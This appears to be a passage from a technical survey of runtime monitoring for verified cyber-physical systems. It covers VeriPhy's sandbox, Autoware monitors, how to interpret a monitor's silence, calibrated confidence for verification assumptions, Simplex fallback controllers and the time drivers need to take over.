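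2. The tool builds a *sandbox*, a program that runs the untrusted controller, applies both checks and substitutes a verified command when the decision check fails. KeYmaera X proves the sandbox safe as well.
3. The sandbox replaces each real number with a pair of 32-bit integers that enclose it. A comparison between overlapping pairs gives "unknown", which the sandbox treats as a failure. Bohrer and colleagues proved, in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, that a check which passes in this arithmetic also passes in exact arithmetic.
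4. CakeML, a compiler with its own proof of correctness, translates the sandbox into machine code for ordinary processors.

The system is safe as long as the program reports no violation of the motion check. The untrusted controller can use any rounding, because the sandbox examines only the controller's output commands.

The proof still rests on assumptions, which Bohrer and colleagues list. The cores of the theorem provers and the solver for real arithmetic must be sound. The translation from one prover to another, partly done by hand, must be accurate. The untrusted controller must not be able to write to the sandbox's memory. The drivers for the sensors and motors must meet their specification, which includes reporting true values.

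The sensor assumption looks the weakest of these in their own experiment. The robot's laser, which measures distance to within 3 centimetres, detected obstacles about 94% of the time, and no proof about machine code helps when it misses one. The small wheeled robot had a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. It started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight at it. One of the two controllers behaved correctly, and the other was built to jump to full speed near the obstacle. The sandbox overruled the faulty controller about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 centimetres to spare, so the machine code worked as intended.

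VeriPhy's motion check is looser than the equations of motion. The robot's model predicts exactly how far it will travel in each cycle, but the safety proof needs only that

d⁺ ≥ v(T − t⁺)

where t⁺ is the time since the last decision. This means that the robot has enough room to finish the cycle at its present speed. Checking only what the proof uses avoids false alarms about harmless deviations, such as a wheel that turns slightly too slowly.

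When the motion check fails, the sandbox exits its control loop and runs the user's unverified recovery code. Bohrer and colleagues simulated an obstacle that moved in ways the model does not allow. The check detected the violation, but the proof no longer applied. They report in the text that emergency stopping kept the simulated robot safe, while their caption for the corresponding graph refers to collisions caused by the environment.

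### Autoware in two simulators

Most tests of these monitors have used small robots or simple simulations. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies the approach to Autoware, an open-source driving system that also runs on real vehicles. The study covers the component that receives a planned route as a series of points with target speeds and computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow it.

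The component's real calculations are too complicated for KeYmaera X to handle easily, so Ishii used an abstract model of a ground robot, adapted from earlier work by Bohrer and colleagues. The model describes the target point as the vehicle sees it, x metres ahead and y metres to the left. In each cycle, the controller may choose any curvature k for its path and any acceleration a that satisfy certain constraints. The target then moves relative to the vehicle according to

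x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a

The model does not include Autoware's method of choosing k and a, but the proof covers any choices that satisfy the constraints.

Ishii monitored three constraints. *Init* must hold at the start of each stretch of driving. *Feas* requires the target to lie within a tolerance ε of the arc along which the vehicle is steering. *Go* limits the acceleration and requires enough distance to reach the target's range of speeds. For a vehicle that is going too fast, it requires

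(1 + |k|ε)² (vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − v_h²)/2B) + ε ≤ x

where v_h is the highest acceptable speed at the target and B the assumed braking. On a straight path, with v_h and ε set to zero and a at its maximum, this is the stopping rule for the car and the wall.

The proof shows that while the constraints hold, the vehicle stays within tolerance of its arc, and that if it comes within ε of the target, its speed is in the acceptable range. Ishii also proved that some sequence of accelerations would bring the vehicle to the target. Autoware might not produce such a sequence, so only experiments could show whether the vehicle would reach its targets.

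The experiment used two simulators and 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. One simulator is a lightweight program supplied with Autoware. The other, AWSIM, uses a physics engine and models the vehicle in more detail. Ishii cut the recordings into stretches, each ending when the vehicle reached or passed its first target. This gave about 2,700 stretches from the lightweight simulator and 2,000 from AWSIM. The results below use tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second.

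| Outcome | Lightweight simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| *Init* did not hold at the start | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Satisfied every constraint and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Satisfied every constraint but missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Violated a constraint but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Violated a constraint and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

No stretch that satisfied the constraints missed its target, at these tolerances or any others that Ishii tried. This is encouraging, but the stretches can overlap and come from at most 163 routes, so they amount to far fewer than thousands of independent trials. The proof does not cover the stretches that violated the constraints, which made up a sixth of the total in one simulator and almost a quarter in the other.

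To estimate how accurately Autoware follows a route, Ishii varied the tolerances to find the values at which satisfying the constraints was most closely associated with reaching the target. These were about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed in both simulators, a lightweight one and AWSIM. With a position tolerance of 0.05 metres, the share of stretches that satisfied every constraint and reached the target fell to 63.9% in the lightweight simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. Testing the estimate on new routes would be fairer, since it was derived from the same runs it describes. Ishii also excluded routes that produced no recording because planning or control had failed, 7 in one simulator and 19 in the other.

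The three constraints mostly serve as the decision check. They use the vehicle's measured position and speed but the controller's commanded acceleration, and nothing checks whether the vehicle's movement between readings follows the equations above. This matters little in the lightweight simulator, because it moves the vehicle by much the same equations. On a real road, weak brakes would show up only indirectly, when the vehicle had too little distance left.

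The value of B has a related weakness. Ishii set it to 1.5 metres per second squared so that *Go* would tolerate most of the unusually large accelerations in the recordings. But *Go* also assumes that much braking is available, and the experiment's settings limited the controller's commands to 1 metre per second squared. From 10 metres per second, a vehicle needs 33 metres to stop at the higher rate and 50 at the lower one. In principle, a vehicle 40 metres from a stopping point could satisfy the constraint even though its controller could no longer stop it in time.

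Ishii derived the monitor by hand, without ModelPlex's automatic proof, and ran it on recordings after the simulations had finished, so it never intervened in a drive. Ishii judges the monitor light enough to run in a moving vehicle, but leaves running it there and proving that the vehicle avoids collisions to future work.

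## Judging what a monitor's silence shows

A monitor should report nothing on most trips. How much its silence shows depends on which events it can observe and whether anything happened that could have triggered a report.

Write M, as before, for the set of traces that the program can produce against the environment model. The monitor receives only a record of the drive, made up of the messages and readings that reach it. If it works correctly, its silence means that

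at least one trace in M would have left the same record so far.

To apply the proof of a safety property P, the engineer needs the stronger fact that the drive itself has followed a trace in M so far. If it has, it has not yet violated P. ModelPlex can establish that the drive has followed such a trace, but only with exact measurements.

If the monitor has stayed silent, the car will keep satisfying P for as long as the drive keeps following M. This is more useful than learning that the car hasn't crashed, which a passenger can already tell. Without a monitor, the drive might have stopped following M an hour ago without anyone noticing.

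### Silence when nothing could have failed

Suppose the monitor for "the driver accelerates only when it is safe" has been silent for twenty minutes when a lorry pulls in ahead and the driver presses the pedal. The silence correctly showed that the assumption had held until then, but not that it would continue to hold. Predicting the next trip from earlier ones requires a statistical argument, such as the 3/n bound, and the trips have to be alike.

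A monitor can stay silent because nothing has tested the assumption. In the weak-brakes example, the motion check could not fail until the car braked, and an hour on an empty motorway may involve no braking. Engineers should therefore count the occasions on which an assumption could have failed, such as each time the car braked, instead of the hours of driving.

A monitor's silence is also evidence only about the assumptions it was given to check. A monitor for the two pedal assumptions gives no warning about worn tyres, although the proof that the car can stop depends on the tyres too. A monitor may also be silent because it has crashed, rather than because it has found no violations. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes service interruption and stale information among the ways monitors fail. One remedy is to have the monitor regularly report that it has checked everything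 up to a certain time, so that a missing report serves as a warning.

### Hidden events and shared sensors

Some events never appear in the record. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) give small examples in which an observer must infer a hidden fault from later signals. In each of the three examples below, a machine without a fault sends the signal p at every step forever.

| Signals after the hidden fault | What the observer can infer |
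|---|---|
| p for ever | Nothing, because faulty and fault-free runs look the same |
| p once more, then r for ever | The fault, two steps after it happens |
| p for any finite number of steps, then r for ever | The fault eventually, with no limit on the delay |

For the machine that sends p forever, silence shows nothing, however long it lasts. For the machine with no limit on the delay, a thousand quiet steps do not rule out a fault at the first step. Silence is informative only for the machine that switches to r after two steps, where it means that no fault happened more than two steps ago. An engineer with a model of the machine can find out which case applies before deployment, since Bollig shows that a model checker can determine this.

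The monitor often depends on the same sensors as the system it checks. If glare hides a stationary lorry from the cruise control's camera, the abstraction engine keeps `safe` true. When the driver then accelerates, the monitor accepts the event because its record shows a safe road. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) identifies this as a special difficulty with software that interprets images, because there is no ground truth during operation about which objects are present. A second sensor of a different kind, such as radar, could reveal a disagreement, though not which of the two is wrong. Similarly, Mitsch and Platzer note that the quantities that determine whether a physical model is accurate may be impossible to measure. The monitor then has to infer them from how other quantities change.

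If engineers know how often a sensor errs, the monitor can report a risk instead of taking the reading at face value. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines the risk after a given record as a weighted sum: the probability of each possible true state multiplied by the danger in that state. For example, suppose a reading of 40 metres is correct with probability 0.98, and otherwise the true distance is 20 metres. Let the chance of a collision be 0.0001 at 40 metres and 0.3 at 20. The risk is

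0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0061

which is about 60 times what the reading alone suggests. Almost all of it comes from the unlikely case. Even the best possible estimate from the record can be wrong on a particular drive, as *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) notes. That paper also defines "cautious" monitors, which never estimate a lower risk than the best possible monitor would.

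### Between two readings

*Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems* (Waga, André and Hasuo, 2021) describes two vehicles driving close together that send their positions to a remote server every ten seconds. The positions at 0, 10 and 20 seconds show no contact, but they don't show whether the vehicles touched at 14 seconds and separated again.

The remedy is to add a *bounding model*, a rough description of how the vehicles can move, and ask whether any movement it allows would fit the readings and include a collision. A simplified version needs only one number. If the gap between the vehicles is g₁ at one reading and g₂ at the next, T seconds later, and the gap can change by at most r metres per second, then the smallest possible gap in between is

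(g₁ + g₂ − rT) / 2

If r = 1 and T = 10, two readings of 6 metres guarantee that the gap never fell below 1 metre. Two readings of 4 metres give a lower bound of −1 metre, so the vehicles may have touched, and the monitor has to raise an alarm even if they stayed 4 metres apart throughout.

Waga and colleagues prove that if their monitor raises no alarm, there was no collision, provided the bounding model includes everything the vehicles can do. This condition is again the containment claim R ⊆ M, but for a cruder model. A crude model is less of a problem here than in model checking, because each new reading removes the error that has built up since the last one.

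Engineers sometimes leave gaps on purpose. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes monitors that skip events to save computing time. It reviews methods that take a record such as a b b c – b c, where the dash marks an unobserved stretch, and estimate the probability that the full trace violated the property. When the monitor reports no violation, these methods estimate the chance that it missed one, based on what usually happens in the gaps.

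### Which assumptions a finite trace can settle

A monitor with a complete and accurate record still has only the beginning of a trace. Let u be that beginning and φ the assumption. The usual three-valued verdict is

- **true** if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- **false** if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- **inconclusive** otherwise

Bollig proves that a verdict of true or false is permanent. If a monitor reports only violations, its silence can mean either true or inconclusive, and only a verdict of true rules out a later violation.

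"The driver never accelerates when it is unsafe" is a safety property, so one unsafe acceleration makes the monitor's verdict false. Until then the verdict is inconclusive, and it can never become true because the driver could still accelerate unsafely later. "The driver eventually releases the pedal" is a liveness property, so the verdict becomes true at the first release but can never become false.

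| Assumption | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Can a finite trace refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver never accelerates when it is unsafe | No | Yes |
| The driver eventually releases the pedal | Yes | No |
| Every press of the pedal is eventually followed by a release | No | No |
| The driver releases the pedal within two seconds of the start | Yes | Yes |
| Every press is followed by a release within two seconds | No | Yes |

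*Monitorability* concerns whether watching a trace can settle a property. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) compare several definitions in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. Under one common definition, a property is monitorable if every finite trace has some finite continuation that produces a verdict of true or false. "Every press is eventually followed by a release" fails this test because, after any finite trace, later events could still satisfy or violate it.

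A property can be monitorable even if its monitor can never detect a violation. For example, "the driver eventually releases the pedal" is monitorable because a release could always come next and confirm it, but no finite trace can show that the driver will never release the pedal. An engineer who must be able to detect every violation from a finite trace needs a safety property.

A weaker definition requires only that some finite trace determines the verdict. Amjad and colleagues give an example that translates roughly into "either the sensor passes its self-test at the second step, or it sends readings infinitely often". The verdict is true as soon as the sensor passes the self-test, but stays inconclusive for ever if it fails. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, observe that engineers usually discard such properties, and argue that a monitor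 can still verify them in part. It would help if the monitor also reported when a verdict has become impossible, so that nobody mistakes its silence for reassurance.

Replacing "eventually" with "within two seconds" makes the assumption about releases testable. The proof still holds, because a driver who always releases the pedal within two seconds also releases it eventually. But the new assumption is stronger, and a driver who holds the pedal for five seconds while overtaking violates it harmlessly. The monitor also needs its own clock. If it acts only when a message arrives, it can fail to detect that two seconds have passed, much as the rover's monitor did not detect the stuck mast until the next command.

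### Verdicts that depend on assumptions

A monitor can also use assumptions to reach a verdict sooner. In *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) rule out every continuation that the assumptions forbid before working out the verdict. They add a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for a record that no allowed trace could have produced.

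Their main example concerns two events, a and b, which can be read as a passed brake test and a brake fault. The property is that a test passes within the first 10 seconds and no fault occurs within the first 20. The assumption is that no fault occurs in the first second or within 10 seconds after a passed test.

The assumption lets the monitor confirm the property at 10 seconds instead of waiting until 20 seconds have passed, because tests passed at 0 and 10 seconds together rule out faults up to 20. The monitor can sometimes reach a verdict even when the exact test times are uncertain. If tests pass at 0, somewhere between 6 and 7, and somewhere between 15 and 16 seconds, the periods they cover still leave no gap before 20 seconds.

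A monitor that cannot observe any faults can return the same verdict. The verdict then depends entirely on the assumption that a passed test rules out a fault for 10 seconds. The monitor cannot check this assumption, because a brake that fails 3 seconds after a passed test leaves the same record as a brake that works.

If the monitor can observe faults, it can detect a false assumption, but the violation may not affect the property being checked. Suppose tests pass at 0 and 15 seconds, and a fault occurs at 24 seconds. The model does not allow a fault 9 seconds after a passed test, so the record is out-of-model. The property still holds, because it concerns only the first 20 seconds.

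### Attaching a probability to silence

Monitors usually report only whether a constraint was violated, with no measure of confidence, according to *CUBICS* (2026), a study of performance estimates for machine-learning components. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) instead estimate the probability that the proof currently applies, using a three-step method described in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*.

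The engineer verifies the system and writes a logical formula recording which combination of assumptions is enough for safety. If the proof requires both working brakes and an accurate distance estimate, the formula is A₁ ∧ A₂ (∧ means "and"). If either of two sensors is enough, it is A₁ ∨ A₂ (∨ means "or"). In their experiments, Ruchkin and colleagues found the assumptions by dividing the possible starting states and model settings into small boxes, running the verifier on each, and keeping the boxes where it succeeded.

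**Build a calibrated monitor for each assumption.** Each monitor outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. It is *calibrated* if the assumption holds on 90% of the occasions when the output is 0.9, and likewise for every other output. Writing M for the output and A for the event that the assumption holds, the paper measures departures from this in three ways:

- expected calibration error: the average of |Pr(A | M) − M|
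- maximum calibration error: the largest value of |Pr(A | M = p) − p| over all p
- conservative calibration error: the largest value of p − Pr(A | M = p), which counts only overconfidence

To correct a badly calibrated monitor, the researchers use Platt scaling, which replaces an output m with

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · log(m / (1 − m)) + d))

They fit c and d to recorded cases where they know whether the assumption held. For instance, c = −0.5 and d = 0 lower an overconfident 0.99 to 0.91. The fitting can penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence.

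**Combine the confidences.** For two assumptions that must both hold, the paper tries five rules:

- multiply the confidences
- multiply them and square the result
- take a weighted average, giving more weight to the monitor whose output varies less
- fit a logistic regression to the two outputs
- update a running estimate with Bayes' rule

The regression and the Bayes rule need recordings in which both monitors ran together. With the other three methods, separate teams can build and calibrate the monitors.

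### Combining 0.95 and 0.90

Suppose the probability that the brakes work as modelled is 0.95, and the probability that the distance estimate is accurate is 0.90. If the two are independent, the probability that both hold is

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

Without independence, the only certainty is that it is at least

0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85

The brakes fail the assumption in 5% of cases, and the estimate fails in 10%. If these failures never overlap, something is wrong in 15% of cases. If they overlap as much as possible, something is wrong in only 10%, so the probability that nothing is wrong can be as high as 0.90.

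The difference between 0.855 and 0.85 is small, but it grows with the number of assumptions. For ten assumptions at 0.95 each, the product is about 0.60 and the guaranteed minimum is 0.50.

Suppose the same probabilities apply to two sensors, and one working sensor is enough. Independence gives 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.855 = 0.995, but only 0.95 is guaranteed. If fog blinds both sensors together, the chance of having no working sensor could be 5% instead of 0.5%. Ruchkin and colleagues call independence conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. That warning is right when one working sensor is enough. When both assumptions must hold, a shared cause makes the failures overlap, so the product is too low, which is the safer error. The product is too high when the failures tend to happen at different times, for example if one sensor fails in bright sun and the other at night.

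These figures depend on the confidences being exact. If each could be 0.05 too high, the guaranteed minimum confidence that both assumptions hold falls from 0.85 to 0.75.

### When the error bounds hold

The paper proves bounds for two assumptions that must both hold. Let M₁ and M₂ be the two outputs, with maximum calibration errors e₁ and e₂. The bound for the product requires that:

- the assumptions are independent of each other, given the combined confidence
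- each monitor's output contains all the relevant information about its assumption, so the combined confidence adds none
- learning the combined confidence does not increase the variance of either output

The expected calibration error of the product is then at most the larger of 4e₁e₂ and

√(Var(M₁) · Var(M₂)) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

With errors of 0.05 and variances of 0.01, the bound is about 0.11. If the outputs jump between extremes and have variances of 0.16, it rises to 0.26. The corresponding bound for the weighted average is never below 0.5, so it has little practical use. Ruchkin and colleagues say the variance condition is hard to prove, though it held in all their experiments.

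A separate theorem limits overconfidence. Even if two monitors are perfectly calibrated, a product of 0.855 for their confidences guarantees only that the chance of both assumptions holding is at least 0.855² ≈ 0.73. The bound is this low because the theorem uses only the product, and we can tell from it that each confidence is at least 0.855 but not what the two were. This bound led the researchers to try squaring the product.

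The passenger cares about safety, not about assumptions, so a last pair of theorems connects them. If the assumptions are enough for safety, overconfidence about safety is no greater than overconfidence about the assumptions. Bounding the error in both directions takes more, because the system may stay safe after an assumption fails. The bound becomes

e₁ + e₂ + e₃

where e₁ now limits how often behaviour outside the model is nevertheless safe, e₂ does the same for behaviour inside the model that violates the assumptions, and e₃ is the combined monitor's own error.

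### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

The researchers tested the method on two simulated systems controlled by neural networks. One was the underpowered car that Peper and colleagues also used. In this test, it had to reach the top of its hill within 110 steps. The proof assumed that the starting position and sensor errors formed a suitable combination, and that the car's motion matched a model with the gentler of two possible slopes. The data came from 2,002 runs.

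The other was an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. It had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds, but it started out heading towards the pipe and needed to turn sharply. The proof assumed that the vehicle had a suitable position and heading, and that it moved as the model described. Across 194 runs, a fin stuck and limited the turn in a third of them on average.

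The results below are for predicting safety. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Confidence used | Car: expected calibration error | Car: ranking score | Vehicle: expected calibration error | Vehicle: ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or current state only | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
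| Match with the model only | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.82 |
| Product squared | 0.213 | 0.78 | 0.239 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.74 | 0.188 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.83 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.328 | 0.76 | 0.140 | 0.92 |

Every combination ranked moments better than either monitor alone. The plain product did well on both systems without needing joint recordings. But a ranking score of 0.78 means that when a safe moment was paired with an unsafe one, the unsafe moment got the higher confidence more than a fifth of the time. The underwater results are also less certain than their 3,880 data points suggest, because moments from the same run are closely related.

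Tuning the monitors against overconfidence worked for the underwater vehicle but not for the product on the mountain car, which still overstated the chance of safety by about 0.18 in its worst range. The tuning had made the monitor of the car's motion more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was above 90%, the range an operator would be most inclined to trust. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidences as an early warning, not as the final judgment of safety.

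### Violations that do no harm

In the mountain car experiment, 18% of the runs that violated an assumption still ended safely, compared with 6% in the underwater vehicle experiment. These shares are low because the researchers looked for assumptions whose failure usually meant danger. When an engineer adds an assumption to speed up a proof, its failure may have no connection to danger.

False alarms outnumber useful ones when danger is rare. Suppose drivers violate an assumption on one trip in 1,000, and one violation in 500 would lead to a collision. In a million trips, the monitor raises 1,000 alarms, and only two are for violations that would lead to a collision. Drivers who have met only harmless alarms may ignore a useful one, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload as a way for monitors to fail. Replacing the assumption with the weakest one that suffices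 would remove many of the harmless alarms but shorten the warning.

A calibrated confidence lets the engineer weigh the two errors directly. Let p be the probability that the system will stay safe, and suppose that missing a danger costs k times as much as a false alarm. Raising an alarm is worthwhile when

(1 − p) · k > p, or p < k / (k + 1)

If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever p falls below about 0.999. The combined monitors in these experiments had expected calibration errors between about 0.08 and 0.33, far too large to distinguish 0.999 from 0.95. By the 3/n rule, checking that an output of 0.999 is justified would take about 3,000 independent occasions with that output and no failures.

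## Responding when an assumption fails

When a monitor detects that an assumption has been violated, the proof no longer covers what the system does next. Many violations are harmless, but the system has to respond before anyone can tell whether this one is, so its designers need to choose the response in advance.

| Response | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a simpler, verified controller | Acts within a fraction of a second and has its own proof | Performs worse, and its proof has assumptions too |
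| Carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over | Needs no person | Abandons the task, and stopping may be dangerous |
| Hand over to a person | A person may cope with a situation that nobody modelled | Takes seconds, and relies on the person responding |
| Continue under a weaker guarantee | Keeps the system working | The weaker guarantee may leave out what matters |
| Withdraw the system and revise the model | Removes the false assumption | Comes too late for the trip in progress |

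No single response is safe in every situation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping immediately can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual way to switch controllers is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple verified controller as the fallback, and a monitor that chooses between them. In each cycle:

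1. The high-performance controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out which states the system could reach before the fallback could take over.
3. If the fallback could keep the system safe from all of those states, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes control and keeps it until the system is well clear of danger.

The architecture is sound only if the switch happens while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Let S be the set of safe states, R the *recoverable* states from which the fallback can keep the system in S, and T the states in which the monitor leaves the high-performance controller in charge. The design needs

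T ⊆ R ⊆ S

The car in the earlier example approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 30 metres from the wall it is in S, because it has not crashed, but it is not in R, because it needs 40 metres to stop. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) calls it a common error to confuse these two sets.

The monitor can also switch because an assumption has failed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a design in which a learned controller may act only while the assumptions behind its safety conditions hold.

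Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, give a switching rule with a proof. Their monitor runs every Δ seconds. Write Reach(s, t) for all the states that the system could reach from s within t seconds, whatever commands the high-performance controller issued. The monitor switches to the fallback if

Reach(s, 2Δ) ⊄ R

If the check passes, the system stays in R for at least 2Δ. The next check comes Δ later. If that one fails, the system still stays in R for at least another Δ, and the fallback, which also runs at least once every Δ, acts within that time. Control returns to the high-performance controller only from states where another 2Δ of arbitrary commands would be harmless. The proof assumes nothing about the high-performance controller except the range of commands it can issue.

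Desai and colleagues state the rule for a "safe" set, but their theorem requires the fallback to work from every state in that set, so that set has to be R. Their battery example does not meet this requirement, because it defines any charge above zero as safe, and a drone high in the air with 1% charge cannot land. The switching rule compensates for this loose definition by landing the drone as soon as the worst possible drain over the next 2Δ could leave too little charge to descend from its maximum height.

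They tested the framework on a simulated surveillance drone, which flew about 1,500 kilometres in 104 hours. The fallbacks took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, and the unverified components were in control more than 96% of the time. In a separate test on a short course, the drone took 10 seconds with the unverified controller alone, 24 with the fallback alone and 14 with both.

The drone also crashed 34 times. In every case the monitor had switched to the fallback, but the computer did not run it in time. If these crashes are in addition to the 109 successes, as the wording suggests, the protection failed almost a quarter of the times it was needed. The theorem assumes that the fallback runs at least once every Δ, but the scheduling software did not guarantee this. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but they had not yet tried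 one.

### The time budget

A switch succeeds only if

t(detection) + t(decision) + t(actuation) ≤ t(available)

where t(available) is the time until the system could leave R. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall. It needs 40 metres to stop, so if it holds its speed it has 10 metres, or 0.5 seconds, to spare. Detection takes up to 0.15 seconds, which includes waiting for the next sensor reading. The decision takes 0.01 seconds and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to take effect. The total is 0.36 seconds, and the car stops 2.8 metres short of the wall.

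If a faulty controller accelerates at 2 metres per second squared until the brakes take effect, the available time drops to 0.35 seconds and the car hits the wall. Engineers therefore have to calculate the available time assuming the worst command the unverified controller can issue.

The decision may take only a small part of the available time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average, and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, of each 50-millisecond control cycle.

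The monitor's look-ahead time mattered much more. In simulations that used the same equations of motion as the proof, looking one cycle ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray by as much as 11.4 metres. Looking 500 milliseconds ahead was enough in a more detailed simulator but led to three violations on the real robot, and only 750 milliseconds worked in every configuration. Because the equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, the proof does not support the 750-millisecond figure, which rests on a limited set of experiments.

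Jäger and colleagues gave the robot two verified fallbacks, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one. The robot is recoverable if either fallback can save it, so the monitor can intervene later. At the 500-millisecond setting, the robot stayed within the limit with either fallback alone but exceeded it three times with both enabled, each time when the system switched to the faster one during a recovery.

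### A fallback that does not need the failed assumption

A verified braking controller cannot be relied on when the brakes are weak, because its proof assumes full braking. For each assumption that the monitor checks, engineers need a fallback whose proof does not depend on that assumption. For example, if a cruise control assumes that the driver won't accelerate when it is unsafe, the fallback can be to brake and ignore the accelerator pedal, which works whatever the driver does. There may be no such fallback for weak brakes.

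A fallback can also depend indirectly on a failed component. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) studied a car with a neural network that detects obstacles and a verifiable lidar program that brakes if the network misses one. The lidar program often stopped the car for obstacles beside its lane, so the researchers let the program use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries.

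They prove that this preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles if lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other. If the fallback instead takes data from a component that also feeds the obstacle detector, one fault can disable both the fallback and the detector, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In ten simulated runs past an obstacle in the next lane, the car finished its route once with the original fallback and seven times with the new one. With an undetected obstacle in its own lane, the unprotected car crashed in all ten runs, while both protected versions stopped every time.

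Their condition concerns how data flow between components, not how often the components fail together. Both detectors read the same camera and lidar data, so glare could mislead both. Suppose that it does, and that a lane error alone causes an accident with probability 0.1, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.9, and a lane error disables the fallback with probability 0.5. The chance of an accident is 0.1 with the original fallback and

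0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.505

with the new one. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal and note that neither design guarantees anything when both detectors fail. With these figures, though, the risk is five times as high. Both designs also assume working sensors, working brakes and stationary obstacles.

### Handing over to a person

Handing control to a person adds the assumption that they will respond within a certain time and then do the right thing. An assumption of this kind failed on the 737 MAX. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers need to take over. The review measures *takeover time* from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

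One review analyzed 520 takeovers and found that drivers needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take control, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another analysis covered 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The distributions have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget based on the average leaves many drivers without enough time.

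For the car approaching the wall at constant speed, the automatic fallback needed about 47 metres in total. Adding 2.72 seconds for a driver raised this to about 102 metres, and adding 19.79 seconds instead raised it to 443 metres.

Drivers also need time after they take control. In an earlier simulator study, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 drivers had to take over at 100 km/h and steer around a crash. Safety and comfort were best when drivers had about 5 to 6 seconds left after their first deliberate input. Adding an average takeover time gives a total of roughly 8 to 9 seconds. Many experiments, including this one, allow 7 seconds, and Mercedes-Benz allows 10.

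At 100 km/h a car covers 278 metres in 10 seconds, so it has to recognise the problem from at least that far away. But if it asks the driver to take over much earlier, the driver may mistake the request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a suitable buffer, but the prediction is then another assumption to check.

Some cars give far less warning. In tests on real vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that one car asked the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. In both cases, the car would leave its lane before an average driver touched the controls.

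A handover therefore needs a backup for drivers who do not respond. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator study in which drivers were allowed to sleep. The car gave them 30 seconds to take over and then came to a standstill. With this backup, safety no longer requires the driver to wake up, but the car must be able to drive safely for another 30 seconds and then stop safely.

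Handing control to the driver makes little sense when the driver's own behaviour violated the model's assumptions, as when the driver is accelerating into danger.

### Weaker guarantees and several candidate models

Engineers can prepare weaker guarantees in advance by proving some properties with fewer assumptions. For example, the proof that the cruise control accelerates only when it believes `safe` uses no assumptions about drivers, so it still holds after a driver presses both pedals.

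*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes an automatic response for synthesised controllers. After a violation, it weakens the assumptions and, when necessary, the guarantees. The paper also warns that changing assumptions during operation can make them too weak and create new vulnerabilities.

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) guard against a wrong model by starting with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and ModelPlex monitors. The system discards a candidate when an observation contradicts it, and takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate.

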